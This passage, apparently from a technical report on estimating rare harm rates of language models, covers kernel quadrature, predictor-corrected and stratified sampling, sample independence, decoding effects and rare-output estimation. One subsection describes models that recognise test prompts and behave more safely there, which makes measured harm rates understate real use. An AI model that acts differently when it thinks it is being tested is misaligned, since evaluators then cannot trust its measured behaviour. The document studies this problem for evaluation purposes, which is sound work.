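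The worst-case error at this decay is 1.9 × 10⁻²², so the bound is 2 × 10⁻¹². The true rate is far lower, at 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, and to get this bound the tester would have to know in advance that only one text was harmful.

Under a more realistic rule, a completion is harmful if its first token is one of ten particular tokens, and the harm rate is 10⁻⁴. With a decay of 1, the error bound is 2.4, which is useless for a number between 0 and 1. With a decay of 1/100, the norm is about 52 and the bound after 1,000 judgements is 1.3. Reducing the bound to 10⁻⁴ would take on the order of 10¹¹ judgements, even if the tester knew the exact norm. By the rule of three, plain sampling gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ after 30,000 harmless completions.

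The posterior variance is not a usable substitute for the bound. At a harm rate of 10⁻⁴, about 90% of samples of 1,000 completions contain no harmful ones, and the fitted amplitude σ² and the stated variance are then zero, as before. Kang and colleagues choose the amplitude from a short list, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With only harmless labels, maximum likelihood would always select the smallest value, so the width of the interval would depend on what that value was.

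### What a Stein kernel would cost

A Stein kernel's embedding is zero, so no formula or pool is needed to compute it. Kang and colleagues use the discrete version from *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Discrete Distributions via Stein Discrepancy* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2018). It requires the ratio p(x⁺)/p(x) at each position, where x⁺ is the text x with the token at that position replaced by the next one in the token cycle. Changing a token changes the probabilities of all the later ones, so the model has to rescore the text for each position. A 100-token completion takes 100 extra forward passes, and 1,000 completions take 100,000. This is feasible, since generating the completions also takes 100,000 steps.

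The bigger problem is the cycle, because the next token in a vocabulary list usually has nothing to do with the current one. The swap therefore turns a fluent sentence into nonsense, and the ratio is close to zero at nearly every position of nearly every completion. The Stein operator then reduces to g(x⁻), which only moves the token back one place in the cycle. Moving the same position back in two texts doesn't affect whether they agree there. So on texts that the model would write, a Stein kernel built from the Hamming kernel is about 100 times the Hamming kernel and has the same weaknesses.

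Its average similarity is still exactly zero because of texts the model almost never writes. If a text contains one nonsensical token and the next token in the cycle repairs it, the ratio can be in the millions. These rare, huge values cancel the ordinary ones in the exact average, but a sample of completions is unlikely to include any of them.

Baum, Kanagawa and Gretton (2022), in *A Kernel Stein Test of Goodness of Fit for Sequential Models*, offer a better construction for text. Their operator compares a text with neighbours made by inserting, deleting or replacing a token, so it can handle texts of different lengths. The neighbours can be plausible alternatives instead of arbitrary ones. In their experiments, a ratio t enters the operator only as t/(1 + t), which never exceeds 1. They also tried a kernel that counts the runs of tokens two texts share, wherever the runs occur, and it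 did better than the Hamming kernel.

The computation required grows with the number of neighbours. In an experiment with GPT-2, Baum and colleagues used questions of at most five tokens after the prompt, edited only the end of each text and considered 16 high-probability tokens. Allowing 16 replacements at every position of a 100-token completion would mean scoring 1,600 altered texts, or 1.6 million for a thousand completions. They also tested whether a sample came from a given model rather than estimating averages.

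In one of their negative results, the test completely failed to detect that a sample had the wrong distribution of lengths, even when the other features of the model were right. This suggests a more basic difficulty with small edits, which give the ratios between the probabilities of neighbouring texts. A refusal and a harmful answer are many edits apart, and most texts in between are garbled and very improbable. The ratios can show which refusals are more likely than others, but they give very little information about the total probability of refusals compared with harmful answers, which determines the harm rate.

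### Kernels on meaning

The case for kernel quadrature is much stronger if the kernel compares what texts mean. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues build such kernels in *Kernel Language Entropy* to detect uncertainty in the meaning of a model's answer, which can be a sign that the answer is made up. A separate language model estimates whether each answer in a pair implies the other. These estimates become the weights of a graph whose nodes are the answers, with stronger links between similar answers.

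One of their kernels, the heat kernel, measures the similarity of two answers by how much heat would spread from one to the other through the graph in time t. If the graph contains only two answers, joined by a link of weight W, their similarity is (1 − e^(−2tW))/2. At t = 1, this is 0.43 for a weight of 1 and 0.09 for a weight of 0.1. In a larger graph, heat also flows through intermediate nodes, so two answers can be similar because both resemble a third.

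This kernel is defined only for the texts in the graph, and adding one text can change the similarities of the others. That doesn't matter for a fixed pool, because the tester only needs to predict the labels within it. The number of comparisons is a bigger obstacle, because Nikitin and colleagues run the comparison model about N² times, which is a million runs for a pool of 1,000 texts and a trillion for a pool of a million. An embedding model needs less compute because it runs once per text, turning each text into a list of numbers that the kernel then compares.

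In the best case, the pool splits into groups of texts with the same meaning, all texts in a group have the same label, and the similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. If the tester judges one text from each group, K is the identity matrix and each judged text's weight is its group's share of the pool. The weighted sum then exactly equals the harmful share of the whole pool.

Suppose the harm rate is 10⁻³, that 100,000 completions form 50 such groups, and that each completion costs one cent to generate and ten dollars to judge. Judging 50 completions then gives a relative error of about 10% for $1,500, while judging the whole pool would cost about $1 million.

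The saving disappears if a group mixes harmful and harmless replies. A kernel might group a reply that begins with a refusal and then complies with ordinary refusals, since most of the text is similar. If the tester judges only an ordinary refusal from that group, the estimate counts the whole group as harmless. At a harm rate of 10⁻³, one misplaced reply in 2,000 can halve the estimate. Grouping by topic does not solve this, because a safety warning and a set of dangerous instructions can cover the same topic.

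### Choosing which completions to judge

Most pools won't divide neatly into groups, so the tester needs another way to choose representative completions. The positively weighted method of Hayakawa and colleagues selects n completions from a pool of N. It starts with n − 1 test functions, numerical features that capture most of the variation in similarity. Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that some weighted set of n completions from the pool has exactly the same average as the whole pool on every feature. The algorithm finds such a set by repeatedly dividing the pool into groups and discarding about half of the groups while preserving the averages.

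With a single feature, two weighted completions are enough to match the pool's average feature value. If four completions have feature values of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 1, their average is 0.3, and the first and last have the same average when weighted 0.7 and 0.3. If the probability of harm rose linearly with the feature, these two would also give the correct average probability. But if only the last completion is harmful, the weighted estimate is 0.3, while the true share of harmful completions is 0.25.

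Hayakawa and colleagues prove that the expected squared worst-case error is at most the sum of two terms. The first is eight times the part of the kernel that the features leave out, averaged over the model's outputs. The second is 2(k₀ − k̄)/N, where N is the number of completions in the pool, k₀ is the average similarity of an output to itself, and k̄ is the average similarity of two random outputs. They recommend a pool of about n² completions for n judgements. With 1,000 judgements and a pool of a million, the second term alone would allow a worst-case error of around 1/1,000, compared with about 1/√1,000 for plain sampling. Features for a general kernel also have to come from a sample, and they describe their guarantee for this version as far from competitive, although it did well in their experiments.

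Rare harm is still difficult for this method. At a harm rate of 10⁻⁶, a pool of a million completions contains about one harmful completion. The features describe the main ways completions differ, and a single unusual text has almost no effect on them, so the thousand selected completions will probably not include the harmful one. If they do, its weight is likely to be around 1/1,000, which makes the estimate about a thousand times too high.

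### Correcting a predictor with fresh samples

All the estimates so far in this section depend on the kernel's predictions being right. The two-step method that Owen suggested as a compromise with Bayesian quadrature removes this dependence. Let g(x) be a prediction of the judge's label, from a kernel or any other source. The tester computes g for a pool of N unjudged completions y₁, …, y_N, then draws n fresh completions x₁, …, xₙ from the model and has the judge label them. The estimate is

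Ĥ = (1/N) Σ g(yⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)]

The first term has the average value of g as its mean. The second has H minus the average value of g. The predictor cancels, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are, provided that the tester fixed g before drawing either set of completions. The variance is

Var(g)/N + Var(h − g)/n

A large pool makes the first part small. The second depends only on the predictor's mistakes.

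Suppose the harm rate is 10⁻³ and the predictor flags 90% of harmful completions and no harmless ones. The difference h − g is then 1 with probability 10⁻⁴ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is a tenth that of h. For a relative error of 10%, plain sampling needs about 100,000 judgements. The corrected estimate needs about 11,000 with a pool of a million, and close to 10,000 with a much larger pool.

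False alarms quickly reduce this advantage. If the predictor also flags one harmless text per thousand completions, h − g equals −1 with probability 10⁻³, and the variance is slightly higher than without a predictor. Multiplying g by a suitable constant helps. For rare harm, the best constant reduces the number of judgements by a factor of about

1 / (1 − recall × precision)

where recall is the share of harmful completions that the predictor flags and precision is the share of flagged completions that are harmful. Here recall is 0.9 and precision is 0.47, so the factor is only 1.7.

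The tester can make better use of the same predictor by judging flagged completions at a higher rate than unflagged ones. Under Neyman allocation, the number of judgements in each group is proportional to the group's share of the pool times the standard deviation of its labels. In the example, flagged completions are 0.19% of the pool but get about 9% of the judgements. The tester then averages the labels within each group and weights the averages by the groups' shares of the pool. This method needs about one eighth as many judgements as plain sampling, despite the false alarms.

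With either method, the harm that the predictor misses limits the saving to about tenfold. It also limits how low an upper bound on the harm rate can be. If the judge finds nothing harmful among n unflagged completions, the harm rate could still be as high as the flagged share plus about 3/n. When the predictor flags almost nothing, this bound is close to 3/n, which is the rule of three, as the coin-toss argument implies.

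The predictor is also hard to train, because at a harm rate of 10⁻³, a thousand judged completions contain one harmful example on average. But the training examples don't have to come from the model under test, because the correction removes any bias they introduce.

### What researchers have tried

There seems to be no published test of kernel quadrature on a language model's harm rate for a single prompt. The closest application is *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind system that uses Bayesian quadrature to estimate how often a model fails on a benchmark. It averages over a fixed list of prompts instead of a model's possible completions, so it can add up the similarities exactly and needs no embedding formula.

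One version of the kernel compares the text of the prompts. Another uses earlier models' results on the same benchmark. If models that failed one question also tended to fail another, this second version treats the two questions as similar, even if their wording is unrelated. The table shows the average absolute error, in percentage points, when estimating Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate from 1% of each benchmark.

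| Benchmark | Random sampling | Kernel on prompt text | Kernel from other models' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (chat safety) | 10.0 | 17.8 | 6.7 |
| DIVE (image safety) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| GQA (questions about images) | 5.2 | 17.7 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 5.3 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| MMLU (law) | 6.3 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 6.2 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
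| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 6.5 | 8.3 | 0.5 |
| ToxicChat (toxic chats) | 6.4 | 12.5 | 0.2 |

The kernel built from other models' results had a lower error than random sampling on all nine benchmarks. The kernel built on unadjusted text embeddings had a higher error than random sampling on seven, and fine-tuning the embeddings on past results gave a lower error than random sampling on four. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing how similar models had done on the same questions. For completions, labels from several cheap judges might similarly help to predict the label of an expensive one.

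Huang and colleagues report that their method needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples than its competitors to get within one percentage point of the true failure rate. That target is too loose for rare harm, since an estimator that always returned zero would meet it for any rate below 1%. In their four safety benchmarks, the model under test judges other content and a failure is a disagreement with human labels, so the benchmarks don't measure harmful outputs.

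The estimator is provably unbiased, but in a different sense from Monte Carlo. The proof assumes that the tested model's results come from the same Gaussian process as those of the earlier models, so the guarantee does not cover a model that fails in new ways. In the experiments, using results from unsuitable models increased the error up to a hundredfold. To avoid this, the system groups models by their past behaviour and gives no estimate if the group has fewer than three members.

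The same Gaussian process can also search for prompts on which a model fails. Huang and colleagues found failures at about two to five times the rate of other generation methods. The system chooses or writes prompts that are predicted to cause failures, so the share that do does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

Research on active testing is closer to the residual correction and Neyman allocation. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) choose which test items to label using a predictor that takes little compute. They find that the predictor can be smaller than the model under test and doesn't need updating as labels come in. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses another model's uncertainty about the meaning of its answers to guide the allocation. It reports an unbiased estimate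 with 22.9% fewer expert labels on average.

That is much less than the eightfold saving in the example above, but ordinary benchmarks leave less room for savings. If failure rates range from 20% to 50% across groups of questions, the labels' standard deviations range only from 0.4 to 0.5, so the best allocation is nearly even. Estimates of rare harm would benefit more if the predictor could find most of the harm.

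*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a method that estimates a separate rate for each prompt from repeated completions and chooses which prompt to sample next. The method uses only the number of completions with each label, not their content. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely and n completions are all harmless, the 95% upper limit on a prompt's rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), or about 3/n.

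## When are a model's samples independent?

The standard error of plain sampling, the rule of three and the Clopper–Pearson interval all assume independent completions. Each token in a completion depends on all the tokens before it, but the tester samples whole completions, and dependence within one completion doesn't make it depend on another.

Two completions for a prompt c are independent if the probability of getting x first and y second is p(x | c) × p(y | c) for every pair of texts x and y. This holds when the model starts each completion from the prompt alone and the program picks the tokens with fresh random numbers. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that such independence is unusual, since people can't completely forget their earlier thoughts and doctors can't undo a treatment to try it again.

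The dependence between tokens does affect how the tester counts. A thousand completions of 200 tokens each are a thousand observations, not 200,000.

Repeated outputs don't mean that a model's samples are dependent. If a stock refusal has a probability of 0.5, about half of independent completions will be that refusal. Independent samples also needn't follow the distribution described in the prompt. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gave models 448 tasks, such as drawing a random number from a named distribution, and queried each model 100 times per task in separate calls. No model produced a plausible sample on more than 40% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so on about 15%. The answers were independent draws from the model's own distribution, which differed from the one in the prompt. A harm rate concerns the model's own distribution, so this failure doesn't affect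 it.

### Several answers in one context

Asking a model for several answers at once makes them depend on each other. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of collecting solutions to school mathematics problems. In parallel sampling, the model solves the problem several times in separate contexts. In enumeration, it lists several solutions in one reply. In iterative sampling, the program shows the model its earlier solutions and asks for another, so if the first solution is x, the second solution y comes from p(y | c, x) instead of p(y | c).

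Both alternatives gave more varied wording for all five models, but the effect on accuracy differed. With iterative sampling, Qwen3-14B's average accuracy fell from 94% to 73%, while Qwen3-8B's stayed at 91%. Part of the drop may come from answers the program failed to read. Still, a tester can't assume that later answers in a context have the same distribution as the first.

Suppose a model's first reply to a request is harmful with probability 0.01. A second reply in the same context is harmful with probability 0.001 if the model refused the first time and 0.5 if it complied. The second reply's overall rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.006. Averaging both replies therefore gives an expected estimate of about 0.008 instead of 0.01, and using more contexts doesn't remove this bias. Asking for a "different" answer could also raise the rate by steering the model away from its usual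 refusal. The first reply in each context is still a valid draw with iterative sampling, but with enumeration even the first item may be biased because the prompt has changed.

Replies within the same conversation can also be dependent. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request on the first turn of 1% of conversations, and in every conversation repeats its first choice to comply or refuse for nine more turns. The share of harmful replies still averages 1%, but 1,000 conversations of ten turns provide only 1,000 independent observations. A standard error calculated as if all 10,000 replies were independent is too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The tester can avoid this error by sampling whole conversations and judging each as one observation.

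AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, may also keep files or notes between tasks. To get independent runs, the tester has to restore the same starting state before each one. Otherwise an event in an early run can change every later run, and the average no longer describes an agent that starts from that state.

### Reused draws and duplicates

Some servers store replies and return the same one when a request comes again. If 10,000 requests all return one stored reply, the estimate is either 0 or 1. It is unbiased, but its variance is H(1 − H), the same as for a single completion. If the reply is harmless, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 95%, not the 0.03% that the rule of three would give for 10,000 independent completions. (Storing the model's calculations for the prompt is harmless by comparison, since the program still draws new tokens each time.)

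Reused random seeds can have a similar effect. If ten machines each run the same prompt with seeds 1 to 1,000, the tester may collect ten copies of the same 1,000 completions. The true standard error is then again √10 times the one calculated by treating all 10,000 as independent. As Wang notes, fixing the seed doesn't change the mean, so the error is only in the variance.

Removing duplicates biases the estimate. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 completions are copies of twenty stock refusals, the other 1,000 are all different, and ten of those are harmful. The plain estimate is 0.1%. After removing duplicates, the tester has 1,020 texts, and the harmful share is 0.98%. The estimate rises almost tenfold because each text now counts once, however likely the model is to produce it. The tester can judge each distinct text only once but should still count every copy.

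Discarding repeats is sampling without replacement, as *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) explains. If the texts already drawn have a total probability of S, the next new text is x with probability p(x | c)/(1 − S). *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020) calls this the restricted distribution. A program can get the same result in one step by adding an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each text's log-probability and keeping the k highest totals. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) applies this trick to sequences by working down the tree of tokens, so the program doesn't have to list every possible text.

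Such draws are dependent, but a tester who knows the probabilities can still estimate the harm rate without bias. After k − 1 distinct texts with a total probability of S, the k-th draw gives the estimate

eₖ = p(x₁ | c)h(x₁) + … + p(xₖ₋₁ | c)h(xₖ₋₁) + (1 − S)h(xₖ)

The first terms are the exact contribution of the texts already drawn. The last term equals the contribution of all the other texts on average, because multiplying by 1 − S cancels the division by 1 − S in the restricted distribution. Each eₖ therefore has an average of H, whatever texts came before, and so does the mean of several eₖ. For example, if the first draw is a refusal whose probability under the model is 0.9 and the second draw is harmful, then e₁ is 0, e₂ is 0.1 and their mean is 0.05, whereas the unweighted share of harmful draws is 0.5.

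Each eₖ averages H regardless of the earlier draws, so the estimates are also uncorrelated and their variances add. If the earlier texts were all harmless, the variance of eₖ is H(1 − S − H), compared with H(1 − H) for an independent draw. The reduction in variance is large when a few refusals have most of the probability and negligible when the probability is spread over many texts.

### Stopping or selecting after seeing results

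Even with independent completions, the estimate can be biased if the tester's choices depend on the labels. Suppose the tester samples until the first harmful completion and reports 1/N, where N is the number of completions drawn. The average of this estimate is

H × ln(1/H) / (1 − H)

If a tester stops at the first harmful completion and reports 1/N, where N is the number of completions sampled, the estimate is too high on average. For a harm rate of 10⁻⁴, it averages about 9.2 × 10⁻⁴, roughly nine times the true rate, because the estimate is very large when a harmful completion appears early. A tester who wants the results to determine when to stop can instead sample until the k-th harmful completion, with k at least 2, and report (k − 1)/(N − 1), which is unbiased.

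Selecting prompts has a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a harm rate of 1%, and the tester draws 100 completions for each. The highest observed rate will be 5% or more in about 97% of such tests. The tester can use these results to pick a prompt, but should then estimate its rate from new completions.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, gives similar advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on separate data from that used for final results, and describes failure to do so as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in eliciting a model's capabilities.

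### More prompts or more completions per prompt?

Completions for the same prompt are independent once the prompt is fixed, but they all share that prompt's harm rate. They are therefore not independent samples of the model's behaviour across prompts when the tester wants the average harm rate over many prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a harm rate of 0.1 and the rest have a rate of zero, so the overall rate is 0.001. The tester can generate at most 10,000 completions.

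| | 10,000 prompts, 1 completion each | 100 prompts, 100 completions each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of harmful completions | 10 | 10 |
| Standard error | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.04 × 10⁻³ |
| Relative error | 32% | 104% |
| Chance of including no bad prompt | practically zero | 37% |

To derive the standard errors, let B be the variance of the harm rate between prompts and W the average variance of a label within a prompt. Here B = 0.01 × 0.1² − 0.001² = 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, and W = 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 × 10⁻⁴. With k prompts and m completions for each, the variance of the overall average is

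B/k + W/(km)

More completions per prompt reduce only the second term. Let ρ = B/(B + W), the share of a label's total variance that comes from differences between prompts. We can then rewrite the variance as

(B + W)/(km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for km independent completions, each with its own prompt. Survey statisticians call the second factor the design effect. In the example ρ is 0.099, so the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.099, or 10.8. The 10,000 completions therefore give the same precision as about 925 independent ones.

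Drawing many completions per prompt can still be sensible when prompts take a lot of work to produce. If one prompt takes as much work as C completions, the most accurate design for a fixed amount of work draws m = √(CW/B) completions per prompt. In this example, m is about 30 when C is 100. Drawing many completions also helps the tester identify bad prompts. If a prompt has a harm rate of 0.1, at least one of 100 completions will almost certainly be harmful.

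The tester doesn't know B and W, so they have to estimate the standard error from the labels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error for evaluation questions that come in related groups, and warns that pooling repeated answers to the same question also violates independence. To calculate the clustered standard error, the tester subtracts the overall average from every label, adds up the differences within each prompt, and squares each prompt's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of labels.

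Suppose one of the 100 prompts produces ten harmful completions out of 100, and the other prompts produce none. The bad prompt's total is 10 − 100 × 0.001 = 9.9, and each of the other 99 totals is −0.1. The squares of these totals add up to 99, so the clustered standard error is √99/10,000, or about 0.001. The usual formula for independent labels gives 0.00032.

Miller found a similar ratio in real evaluations of Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On two other tests, the ratios were 1.88 and 1.10. The DROP ratio comes from different questions about the same passage, although *evalci* (2026), a software library that calculates clustered standard errors, attributes the threefold difference to repeated sampling of the same item.

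Clustered standard errors don't help if the sample misses all the bad prompts, which happens 37% of the time in the example. All 10,000 labels are then zero, and so is the clustered standard error. Applying the rule of three to all the labels would give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴, well below the true rate of 10⁻³. Applying it to one completion from each prompt gives a valid bound of about 3 × 10⁻².

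The right standard error also depends on which prompts the conclusion covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, according to NIST's summary in *New Report*. For a fixed list of 100 prompts with exactly one bad one, the standard error is 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, because the choice of prompts is no longer random. For the population of prompts, the standard error is 1.04 × 10⁻³.

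The framework also includes regression models that separate variation between questions from inconsistency in answers to the same question. According to NIST, these models give narrower intervals but need more assumptions. Such models typically assume that question difficulties follow a normal distribution, which would poorly describe a set of prompts where nearly all are safe and a few are dangerous.

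Angell and colleagues drew more than three million completions per model in their repeated-sampling experiment, but for only 313 requests. The completions allow fairly precise estimates for those requests. But if ρ were 0.1, the design effect for estimates about harmful requests in general would be about 1,000, so three million completions would be only as informative as about 3,000 independent ones.

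### Independent samples from the wrong distribution

A tester can also draw independent completions from a different distribution than the one users get. More samples then give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates random variation across items, prompt wordings and repeats, which averaging reduces, from the effects of temperature, model and scoring method. More data at one setting doesn't reduce those effects, so the paper recommends averaging across settings or reporting how much the results change between them.

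**Temperature.** At temperature T, each token's probability is proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. Suppose a reply can start in only two ways, refusing with probability 0.98 or complying with probability 0.02. At temperature 0.5, the probability of complying falls to 0.02²/(0.02² + 0.98²), or about 0.0004, 48 times lower. Under greedy decoding, it is zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance, because this can bias the result and even increase the variance between questions.

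Top-p decoding, a common method, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, and discards the rest. With a threshold of 0.95, it would keep only the refusal in this example, so the model could never comply. Troshin and colleagues used this threshold with a temperature of 0.6, following the Qwen developers' recommendations. These settings are reasonable for solving mathematics problems, but a harm test that uses them could miss behaviour that appears when a user changes them.

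Min-p decoding removes every token whose probability is below a fixed fraction of the most probable token's. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fraction of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ to make training more stable. Even a cutoff this small could remove very rare harmful outputs, such as one that starts with a token of probability 10⁻⁶.

**The model being served.** The International Network warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because some store its weights at lower precision. A provider can also change its configuration, or a bug can degrade the model. If a model's harm rate changes from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ halfway through a test, the average is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is not the rate of either version. The Network therefore asks evaluators to record the model version, provider and settings with the results.

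### Rounding and scoring software

The same model on the same server doesn't always compute exactly the same probabilities. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The order can depend on how many requests the server processes together, and hence on how busy it is.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured the effect with 1,000 greedy completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" by a large Qwen model. In theory they should all have been identical, but there were 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the software kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 completions were identical. Judging one greedy completion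 therefore gives the exact harm rate only if the software is deterministic. The 80 texts differ only because rounding changed which token was most probable, so they are not a random sample at temperature 1.

Importance sampling is more sensitive to such differences because it uses the probabilities themselves. Developers often generate text with software built for speed and compute probabilities with separate training software. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average difference in token probabilities is small but that the largest can reach 1.0, so one program gives a token a probability near 1 and the other gives it a probability near 0.

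The differences are largest for improbable tokens. Li and colleagues prove that if the two programs' raw scores for each token differ by at most ε, the log-probabilities they give a token with probability p differ by at most about 2ε(1 − p), which is close to zero for a nearly certain token and close to 2ε for a rare one. They also find that when the generating software picks a rare token, it has usually given that token a higher probability than the training software would. These errors add up over a long completion.

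The denominator of an importance weight must be the probability that the generating software used. Suppose that software gave every token of a 200-token harmful reply 0.5% more probability than the scoring software later calculates. Using the scoring software's probabilities would then make the reply's weight 1.005²⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times too large. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) says that the generating software must return its probabilities at decoding time. The paper also distinguishes token weights from whole-sequence weights, which are unbiased for different quantities. Estimating a harm rate requires the weight of the whole completion, because a single token's weight doesn't correct for how the proposal chose the earlier tokens.

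With the recorded probabilities, the estimate is unbiased for the model as the scoring software computes it, but the variance can be very high. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, so a small rounding difference can change which ones the model uses. In one trained model, their upper bound on the squared error was more than twenty times higher with exact token weights than with no correction. They cap the largest weights, which lowers the variance but adds some bias. Their experiments are about training, but the weights have the same form.

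This affects the proposals of Angell and colleagues, which switch to the target model after the first few tokens. The later tokens have a ratio of exactly 1 only if both probabilities come from the same calculation. If one comes from the generating software and the other from the scoring software, every later token adds noise again. Plain sampling avoids the problem because its estimate doesn't use token probabilities.

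### When the model behaves differently in a test

A model's behaviour may also change when something in the prompt suggests a test. The International Network treats this as a threat to external validity, meaning whether test results carry over to real use. Some models mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and the Network asks evaluators to report this. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and measuring this is an open research problem.

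Suppose a model recognises 90% of test prompts as tests and never replies harmfully to those, but behaves normally on the rest. The measured harm rate would be a tenth of the rate in real use. Ten million independent samples would only make the estimate of that lower rate more precise. Importance weights can't correct the error either, because they adjust for a known difference between two distributions, and the tester doesn't know how the model would have replied if it hadn't recognised the test. The tester would have to remove the cues that reveal the test, for example by using prompts from real conversations.

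### Expected counts and the chance of any harm

If each of a million replies is harmful with probability 10⁻⁶, the expected number of harmful replies is one, whether or not the replies are independent. This is because the number of harmful replies is the sum of the labels, and the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. But the probability of at least one harmful reply depends on how the replies are related.

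| How the million replies arise | Expected number harmful | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 1 | 63% |
| One stored reply goes to every user | 1 | 0.0001% |
| A fault raises the rate to 10⁻³ on one day in 1,000, and the rate is otherwise zero | 1 | 0.1% |
| The model gives each of a million equally probable texts once, and one is harmful | 1 | 100% |

In the second and third rows, harm is much less likely to occur, but when it does, it affects a million users in the second row and about a thousand in the third. The last row is sampling without replacement, which is certain to reach the harmful text eventually. Without an assumption about dependence, the tester can say only that the chance of at least one harmful reply is no higher than the expected number of harmful replies. This limit is useful when the expected number is 0.01 but is uninformative when it is 1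 or more.

### What kernel quadrature needs instead

The error bound for kernel quadrature doesn't require independent samples. The theorem of Kang and colleagues requires that the judged outputs are all different and that the function has a finite norm under the kernel. The proof takes the judged outputs as given, however the tester found them. They could come from a list in one context, a Markov chain or the tester's own writing, and the tester could choose each one after seeing the earlier labels.

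Repeats are normal in independent sampling but a problem here. Kang and colleagues saw notably larger errors in their experiments when they allowed repeats.

Kernel quadrature still needs the right distribution, because the kernel mean embedding is an average over the model's outputs. An embedding calculated at temperature 0.5 gives weights for estimating the harm rate at temperature 0.5, wherever the judged completions came from. If the tester estimates the embedding from a pool of completions, dependence among them matters again. For example, 10,000 copies of one stored reply would give an embedding that describes only that reply.

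## Can the model's internals or a less safe variant supply the missing information?

Kernel quadrature gets its extra information from an assumed similarity between outputs. A tester could also use the model's activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers it computes before producing each token. These can show that a rare output was close to happening even when it didn't happen. Developers may also have a less safe version of the same model, in which the harmful behaviour is common enough to count. To estimate the rate of the rare event from either source, the tester needs an assumption about how the evidence relates to that rate.

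### Rare outputs on random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a problem in which only the input is random. A program draws each token of a prompt independently from a fixed list, such as English words or fragments of Python code, and the model always outputs its most probable next token. The task is to estimate the probability that this output is a particular token. A harm rate can be expressed in the same form by treating the random numbers used to sample the model's output as part of the input, but these experiments cover only a single output token.

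Wu and Hilton tested small transformers with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions. For each combination, they ran the model on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) and usually chose 256 target tokens with observed frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was then limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs, so plain sampling would usually not produce a given target token even once.

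Two of their methods use importance sampling. One treats each position in the prompt separately and favours input tokens that raise the target token's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. The other uses a Metropolis–Hastings chain, which can also find combinations of tokens that together raise the logit.

Their other two methods use activation extrapolation. Both run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to its activations or logits, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. Neither needs an example of the rare output. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The other is called quadratic logit decomposition.

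If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is r − ln r − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. The table gives the average over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal fit to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
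| Importance sampling, Markov chain | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

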